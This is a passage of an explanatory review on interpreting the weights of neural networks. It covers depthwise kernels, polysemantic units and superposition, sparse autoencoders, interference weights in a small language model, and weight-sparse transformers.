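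The blob was the closest match for 4,176 of the network's 6,624 kernels, or 63%. It has a weight of 0.92 at the centre, about 0.15 at the four nearest positions and values close to zero elsewhere. The shift b adds the same amount to all 49 weights, which adds b times the sum of the activations in the window to the kernel's output. Most of the network's kernels therefore roughly blur the central activation slightly and add or subtract a multiple of that sum.

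### Legible kernels that do not identify a detector

A reader can look at a deep depthwise kernel and see what spatial operation it performs, such as subtracting the surroundings from the centre. But this does not show whether the unit detects fur, wheels or lettering.

Suppose two channels have the same depthwise kernel, which subtracts the activation above a position from the activation below it. Channel 1 responds to wheels and channel 2 to windows. In the middle of a car, with a wheel below and a window above, the kernel gives 1 for channel 1 and −1 for channel 2. A unit with pointwise weights of 1 and −1 outputs 1 + 1 = 2 and is a simple car detector. A unit with weights of 1 and 1 uses the same depthwise kernels but outputs 0 for the same car.

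The features in the two channels matter just as much, as they do in any hidden layer. A printed depthwise kernel looks as orderly as a first-layer filter, but it shows only in greyscale how one channel is filtered, without identifying the feature that channel carries. The pointwise weights that combine the channels are single numbers, so they have no spatial pattern to print.

The small number of patterns makes this worse. In a layer with 768 channels and eight patterns, at least 96 channels must share the same pattern, whatever features they carry.

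Even a unit's spatial operation can be hard to infer from the kernels. The eight patterns include horizontal and vertical changes but no slanted ones. In principle this is no obstacle, because the rate of change in any direction φ is a weighted sum of the two:

∂φ = cos φ ∂x + sin φ ∂y

At 45 degrees, both weights are about 0.71. But Lindeberg and colleagues point out that each depthwise kernel applies to a different channel. The pointwise step can add the horizontal change in one channel to the vertical change in another, but this gives a slanted edge detector only if the two channels carry much the same feature. They therefore treat such combinations as a property of the whole population of kernels rather than of individual kernels.

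Tidy kernels also do not seem to make units easier to understand through methods other than viewing the filters. People predicted activations from example images less accurately for ConvNeXt than for InceptionV1.

### Kernels borrowed from another task

The recurring patterns led the same group to propose, in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues, 2024), that some sets of depthwise kernels suit visual data in general, and that training moves towards them whatever the dataset, task or architecture. The hypothesis conflicts with a common view that filters become more specialised in deeper layers.

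Much of the evidence for that view comes from *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* by Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014). They defined a feature learned on one task as general to the extent that it is useful for another. To measure this, they trained a network much like AlexNet on half of ImageNet's classes, copied its first n layers into a new network, froze them and trained the rest on the other half of the classes.

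When the classes were divided at random, the first two layers transferred almost perfectly, but accuracy fell as more layers were frozen. The change of task caused only part of this fall. Accuracy also fell when Yosinski and colleagues froze a network's own early layers and retrained the rest on the same classes, especially when they froze the first four or five. Units in neighbouring layers had evidently adapted to each other in ways that the new layers could not recover. Specialisation was the main cause only in the sixth and seventh layers. It mattered more when one half of the classes contained man-made things and the other natural ones. Freezing all seven layers then reduced accuracy by 25%, compared with 8% for the random division.

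Babaiee and colleagues repeated the experiment with man-made and natural classes on ConvNeXt Tiny, but copied and froze only the depthwise kernels. A network trained normally on the natural classes was 86.9% accurate, and so was one whose depthwise kernels all came from the network trained on man-made classes. Accuracy was 86.2% when the researchers shuffled the borrowed kernels across layers, and 86.9% when they used only those from the first three layers and repeated them throughout the network. Those three layers have 288 kernels, so each kernel was used for about 23 channels.

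When eight patterns replaced the kernels, all other weights stayed fixed, so each new kernel had to do nearly the same job as the old one. In these experiments, the researchers trained all the other weights after putting the kernels in place. The success of the shuffled kernels therefore shows that a network can learn to work with them, but not that a trained network would still work if its kernels were shuffled.

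Lindeberg and colleagues' best set of eight formula-based kernels gave 65.7% accuracy when put into an already trained ConvNeXtV2 Tiny. When they froze those kernels and retrained the rest of the network around them, accuracy rose to 82.5%, compared with 82.8% for ordinary training. To help the network, they used an already trained one to choose the kernel for each channel and started the other weights from pretrained values.

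The comparison with 2014 is also uneven, because Yosinski and colleagues froze whole layers, including the weights that mix channels. ConvNeXt Tiny's depthwise kernels contain only about 325,000 of its 28 million parameters, or 1.2%, so almost all of the network's weights could still adapt to the new classes.

### How well random kernels do

A network that can adapt this much might work well enough even with kernels that have learned nothing. Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, froze all spatial filters at their random starting values and trained everything else, including the pointwise convolutions. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by only 3 to 8 percentage points in ResNet-50, MobileNet and several similar networks, but by 35 points in ResNet-18. ResNet-50 has a pointwise convolution after each ordinary 3×3 convolution that can combine the random filters into more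 useful ones, whereas ResNet-18 has no such step.

In *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*, Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025) found that networks that learned only the channel mixing came close to the accuracy of fully trained ones, while networks that learned only the spatial kernels were far behind. This held for ConvMixer, which has one depthwise kernel per channel, and for modified ResNets. Some spatial filtering is still necessary, since accuracy collapsed when the kernels only copied the centre position.

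Most of what such a network learns about its task therefore seems to be in the pointwise weights. This also limits what the transfer test can show. Borrowed kernels lose nothing, which is evidence that they are general, but if even random kernels lose only a few points after retraining, the possible difference between kernels is small. It is probably larger for ConvNeXt than for these networks, because Gavrikov and Keuper found that the disadvantage of random filters grows with filter size.

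Experiments with small datasets give the hypothesis better support. Babaiee and colleagues trained a very small version of ConvNeXt, called Femto, to recognise breeds of cats and dogs from about 4,000 photographs. With frozen kernels already trained on the same photographs, it reached 52.4% accuracy. Kernels from a network trained on 75,000 photographs of food gave 61.9%, and kernels from one trained on 50,000 sketches gave 63.9%. Kernels from the pet network lowered accuracy on food by 9 points.

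Kernels trained on a larger collection of images were usually better, even when the subject was unrelated, but kernels from ImageNet's 1.2 million images gave only 56.0% on pets. The eight fixed patterns did best, with 66.4%. A few thousand photographs are probably too few to train clean kernels, so clean kernels from any source help.

### Pointwise weights and ordinary convolutions

*The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, subtitled "Deep Filters Are General", uses "filter" to mean a depthwise kernel. The weights connecting a unit to the layer below also include pointwise weights, and the evidence that those are general is much less clear.

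Babaiee and colleagues froze the pointwise weights and trained the rest. On food photographs, accuracy fell from 87.6% to 63.6%, even though the frozen weights came from a network trained on the same photographs. Accuracy fell by similar amounts with weights from other datasets. The test therefore can't show whether pointwise weights are general, specialised or a mixture of both, because the losses may only mean that the other weights are hard to train around frozen ones. The researchers don't claim that it can. They suspect that the losses come from layers adapting to each other, as Yosinski and colleagues had found.

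Babaiee and colleagues also tested ordinary convolutions. They copied and froze all 49 convolutional layers of ResNet-50, which kept 92.5% of its accuracy on the natural classes. The smaller ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 kept much less. The researchers argue that if specialisation were a natural result of depth, the deeper and more accurate networks should have done worse. But ResNet-50 ends with 2,048 channels and the two smaller networks with 512, so its new classifier had four times as many features to use. Some of these could suit the new classes even if most were specialised.

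They also reversed the test on ResNet-18, freezing the last layers and training the earlier ones. The result would mean that late layers are general and early ones specialised if it were interpreted in the same way as the 2014 results. This is a good reason to doubt that freezing layers measures specialisation, but it also weakens the case for generality, which rests largely on the same kind of test. In an ordinary convolution, the same weights encode both the spatial pattern and the channel mixing, so nobody can freeze one and retrain the other to see which is general.

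## Units that respond to several unrelated things

Unit 55 in layer mixed4e of InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Its optimised images show eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, so Olah and colleagues conclude that it isn't detecting some subtle property that cats and cars share. A unit that responds strongly to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. Such units complicate every method of interpreting deep layers, including interpreting a weight from the labels of the two units it connects.

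### One unit, several meanings

Suppose a unit has a bias of −1 and weights of 1 on four channels, which detect cats' eyes, whiskers, headlights and car grilles. A cat's face activates the first two channels and a car activates the other two, so each gives 2 − 1 = 1. A visualisation of the filter shows four equally bright slices, one per channel. Even with every channel correctly labelled, a reader cannot tell from the slices that eyes are grouped with whiskers and headlights with grilles, or rule out that the unit detects cats sitting on cars. The channels form two groups only because the cat features and car features rarely appear together in photographs, and the filter's weights contain no information about that.

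Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) report in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* that channel 1660 in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. They warn that an image optimised for such a channel may show only one of the things it responds to or mix them together. Their own image for channel 1660, optimised with MACO, contains both cauliflower patterns and parts of clocks. Generating several images for a unit, as Zhou and colleagues do with a diffusion model, gives a better chance of seeing each thing separately.

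The dataset examples that activate a unit most strongly can hide something else it responds to. If cats activate a unit by up to 10 and cars by up to 7, and a few dozen photographs of cats score above 7, the nine strongest photographs will all show cats. Gorton therefore divided the range from zero to the highest activation into ten equal intervals and picked photographs at random from each. This requires looking at more photographs, but the cars would appear in the lower intervals.

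### Splitting the incoming weights

The filter of a polysemantic unit contains separable patterns, which can be found using images. For each class, Hesse and colleagues measured how much every channel in the previous layer contributes to channel 1660. A channel that detects one thing shared by two classes, such as fur, should get its input from much the same channels for both. For clocks and cauliflowers, the two lists of contributions had a cosine similarity of 0.47, below the limit of 0.5 they had set.

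They then replaced the channel with three new ones. The first leaves out the weights that matter mainly for cauliflowers, and the second leaves out those that matter mainly for clocks. Both include the remaining weights, so the third channel contains only those, and the network subtracts it to avoid counting them twice. If the clock weights contribute 3, the cauliflower weights 4 and the remaining weights 1, the new channels give (3 + 1) + (4 + 1) − 1 = 8, the same as the original.

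Hesse and colleagues split every channel in the layer that met their criterion into two new channels, one for each concept. For images of the first concept, the first new channel averaged 114% of the original activation and the second −9%. For images of the second concept, the figures were −21% and 125%. The method separates the concepts well, but it requires class labels and handles only two concepts at a time.

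In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) removed both restrictions. Their program collects the image positions that activate a unit most, groups them by which earlier units contributed, and splits the unit into one subunit per group, dividing each incoming weight among the subunits. The subunits' weights add up to the original weights, so the network computes exactly what it did before. But the grouping starts from the strongest activations, so it could miss a meaning that activates the unit only weakly.

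### Three features in two units

Olah and colleagues found a clue to why polysemantic units form. InceptionV1's layer mixed4c has a fairly pure car detector, but the next layer does not. Instead, the information about cars goes to several units that mainly detect other things, particularly dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, where a layer represents more features than it has units by using a combination of units for each feature.

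Two units are enough to store three features:

| In the image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 |
| Car | 1 | 1 |

Both units are polysemantic, since unit 1 responds to cats and cars and unit 2 to dogs and cars. Yet the next layer can recover all three features, writing u₁ and u₂ for the two activations:

cat = ReLU(u₁ − u₂)
dog = ReLU(u₂ − u₁)
car = ReLU(u₁ + u₂ − 1)

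For a car, these give 0, 0 and 1. The scheme fails when a cat and a dog appear together, because the activations are then 1 and 1, the same as for a car. Superposition therefore suits features that rarely occur in the same place. It also works better in large layers. A layer of n units has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n, so a large layer can represent many more than n features with only slight interference between them.

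Units that respond to several things also make weights harder to interpret. The cat detector above has a weight of 1 on unit 1 and −1 on unit 2. Taken one unit at a time, these weights make it look as if cats and cars excite the detector while dogs and cars inhibit it. The detector's connection to a feature is found by multiplying each weight by that feature's activation in the unit and adding the results, which gives 1 for cats, −1 for dogs and 1 − 1 = 0 for cars.

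The later unit's connections to cats, dogs and cars depend on only two weights, so training can't set all three independently. The connection to cars always equals the connection to cats plus the connection to dogs. For the unit to respond to cats and ignore cars, dogs must inhibit it, even if that serves no purpose. The number of connections grows when the later unit also has several meanings. Olah and colleagues point out that a link between two units with five meanings each amounts to 25 connections, which can't be considered individually.

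A shortage of units may not be the only cause of polysemanticity. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work in which polysemantic units arose incidentally, from noise or from a penalty that encourages sparse activations. Superposition explains the car detector in mixed4c better than these incidental causes do, because the network had a clean car unit and then mixed its signal with others, but this is only one example.

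### What sparse autoencoders found in image networks

If features are combinations of units, a researcher needs a way to find the combinations. A sparse autoencoder takes the activations x of a layer at one position and computes a longer list of feature activations f(x), most of which should be zero. It then rebuilds x by adding up one direction per feature, each multiplied by that feature's activation. Writing x̂ for the rebuilt version, *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives the usual training objective, which is to minimise the average of

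|x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ(x)|

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, the second penalises feature activations, and λ sets the balance between them. For the activations (1, 1) in the example, the autoencoder could use one unit of "cat" and one of "dog", for a penalty of 2λ. It could also use the car direction, which is (0.71, 0.71) when scaled to length 1, with an activation of 1.41 and a penalty of 1.41λ. Both options reconstruct (1, 1) perfectly, so the total loss is lower with "car", even when the image shows a cat beside a dog.

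In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues used the method to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer language model. The following year, Gorton applied it to InceptionV1's five early layers, training on 5 billion sets of activations and using two to eight times as many features as units. The features included curve detectors at orientations that no single unit covers, and they also explained some units that had been hard to describe. For example, unit 44 in the layer conv2d1, which Olah's group could not categorise, contributes to features for brightness gradients at several angles, for colour contrast and for complex Gabor patterns. Another unit, which detects boundaries and responds more strongly when there is fur on one side, splits into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur.

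The features are also spread across InceptionV1's branches, the parallel convolutions of different sizes that the network runs from its fourth layer on. Gorton at first assumed that each feature would stay within one branch, but later experiments showed that even the most concentrated feature in mixed3b had only about 80% of its positive weights in the 5×5 branch. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* found a similar spread in a later layer, mixed4d, where most features for parts of animals had roughly 40% to 60% of their weight in the 5×5 branch. Looking at the filters of one branch therefore shows only part of what produces a feature.

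Units like these also appear outside InceptionV1. In *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained a convolutional network on over 100,000 microscope images of neurons derived from healthy people and patients with Parkinson's disease. Some of its channels responded to both mitochondria and lysosomes, two different structures inside the cell. A sparse autoencoder separated these channels into features that each responded to one kind of structure.

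These features look cleaner than units, but a network might not use them. Flovik (2025) tested this in *SALVE* on a ResNet-18 trained to recognise a few ImageNet classes, using features found in the averaged activations just before the classifier. Flovik picked the feature most closely associated with churches and shrank the classifier's weights on each channel in proportion to that channel's part in the feature. Accuracy on churches fell to almost zero, while accuracy on the other classes hardly changed. Suppressing a feature for tower shapes lowered accuracy on petrol pumps, some of which are tall columns, but had little effect on churches, which the network can also recognise by their steeples or stained glass. This is good evidence that the features affect the network's answers, but such evidence is easiest to obtain at this layer, where only one set of weights separates the features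 from the classes.

### Objections to sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder only approximates the layer it describes. In Park and colleagues' experiments, an autoencoder with 4,096 features and a weak penalty used about 13 features at a time and left 24% of the variation in the activations unexplained. With the strong penalty that the researchers chose for interpretation, it used about 3 and left 72% unexplained. A simple classifier could still tell healthy neurons and three mutations apart with 88.2% accuracy from these features, compared with 90.3% from the original channels. The missing 72% is part of what the next layer receives, so an account of the weights based on the clean features leaves out most of the signal, even if that part seems to matter little for this task. The exact splitting in *DUNE* avoids this loss, but it divides existing units and does not look for features spread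 over many of them.

The features can also change from one training run to the next. In a comparison by Bağcı and colleagues, an ordinary sparse autoencoder does not give similar results on repeated runs. A variant called the archetypal sparse autoencoder does, but it is still an approximation. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that an autoencoder's features may not be reproducible even when it functions well. Hesse and colleagues cite work that applied sparse autoencoders to transformers with random weights and still got interpretable results. A feature that looks meaningful is therefore weak evidence that the network learned it. Interventions like Flovik's answer this objection better than more pictures would, because removing something the network ignores should change nothing.

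A further objection is that the number of curve detectors would depend on the settings of the sparse autoencoder. Orientation is continuous, and two numbers, cos θ and sin θ, can describe every angle θ, but a sparse autoencoder has to divide the circle into slices and give each slice its own feature. With 8 features, each would cover 45 degrees, and with 16, each would cover 22.5 degrees.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, replaced single directions with blocks of several directions that switch on together. One block in InceptionV1 was active for curves at every orientation. The block had 16 dimensions available, but three wave-like patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in its output as a curve turned. The first repeats after a full turn, the second after half a turn and the third after a third of a turn. The second pattern would explain why some of InceptionV1's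 curve units respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned by 180 degrees.

Fel and colleagues conclude that the many separate curve features come from the autoencoder, not the network. This is persuasive for the features that Gorton added, but less so for the ten original curve detectors, which are units of the network and exist without an autoencoder. Fel and colleagues' results on artificial data support their more general point. When they built activations from known shapes such as circles and spheres, single blocks recovered 93% to 97% of each shape's variation, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

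### Large weights that do nothing useful

Even with a perfect set of features, the weights between them could be misleading, because the features are connected through a limited number of units. The unwanted link from dogs in the two-unit example arises this way, and it would remain even if every label were correct.

In the Anthropic study *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for such links in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 4,096 and predicts the next token. One path leads directly from the current token to the prediction through 256 channels. Multiplying the weights on both sides of those channels gives a connection from every token to every possible next token, about 16.8 million in all. The network stores only about 2.1 million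 numbers for this path, so the connections can't all be set independently.

In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct connection from "IN" leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Other paths usually outweigh it, so there was little pressure during training to remove it. A wrong label can't explain this connection, because both ends of it are known pieces of text.

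Extracted features have the same problem. Turner and colleagues replaced the model's hidden units with 4,096 features from a transcoder trained to imitate them. One feature responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights, which promote tokens in Arabic script, are useless or harmful. But for a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights promote Chinese characters and punctuation. A reader who sees only the weights can't tell which case applies.

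The researchers therefore estimated each weight's effectiveness, or how much the model's predictions would change without it, averaged over about 537 million tokens. Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, meaning the probability given to the correct token fell by about 1% on average. Removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1 nats. Choosing which weights to remove by their size gave much worse results.

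This is a real gain, but the model is still hard to read. Writing out all the connections between tokens, positions, features and predictions had turned 2.9 million parameters into 331 million weights, so the remaining 15% is still about 50 million. Many of these are useful. Nearly half of all the weights in a random sample lowered the loss on average, though often by very little. Turner and colleagues doubt that a better measure of importance would allow much more pruning, and suspect that the model needs an entirely different set of features.

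### Training a network to have few connections

One can also force a network to do without most of its weights during training, rather than cleaning them up afterwards. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until the sparsest models had only about one in 1,000 left. A unit with so few connections has less opportunity to take part in many unrelated computations.

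The researchers then looked for the smallest part of each model that could do each of 20 simple tasks. On average, these circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits from an ordinary model with the same overall loss. One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. Its circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later step uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to decide which closing mark to write. The main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 in the circuit, so a person could look at every one.

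Another circuit determines whether a list is nested inside another list by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. If this account is right, a long list should dilute the average and cause mistakes. The full model did fail on long lists, as predicted. Predicting this unexpected error is stronger evidence for the account than fitting the cases it was based on.

Gao and colleagues interpreted circuits by hand, choosing ones that seemed simple, and each took about a day of work. Turner and colleagues also report a replication by Drori, who found that such circuits can be small and interpretable but still unfaithful to what the full model computes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, notes that training sparse models takes substantially more computation than usual and that interpretability is hard to preserve beyond tens of millions of nonzero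 weights. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and they have begun training them to imitate parts of ordinary models instead.

### Descriptions from weights alone

Some features of ordinary language models are simple enough to describe from their weights. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents WeightLens, a method that works through a model's transcoder features from the first layer to the last. For each feature, it projects the feature's weights onto the vocabulary and keeps only the tokens whose connections are much stronger than the rest. It also adds the tokens that describe any earlier features with unusually strong connections to this one. Finally, it runs the model on each candidate token and discards those that do not activate the feature.

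This last step removes connections like the one from "IN" to "utions". Because of this step, WeightLens does not rely purely on weights, but it needs no dataset and no second language model to write the descriptions. It produced a confirmed description for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. These descriptions specified what activates a feature about as well as, or better than, descriptions based on strongly activating text. They covered less of what activates it, probably because many features also depend on the surrounding words. In Gemma and Llama, the share of features WeightLens could describe was highest in the early layers, dropped in the middle ones and partly recovered in the later ones.

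Turner, Gao, Golimblevskaia and their colleagues studied language models rather than convolutional networks. Language models are easier to study this way because every token has a known identity at both the input and the output, whereas an image network has only colours at its input and class names at its output. Each connection between two features in a convolutional layer is also a grid of weights, one for each relative position, so there would be more weights to interpret and more room for interference. Turner and colleagues mention that pruning followed by retraining can remove about 90% of the parameters of vision models without loss of accuracy, but whether the remaining weights would be any easier to interpret is an open question.
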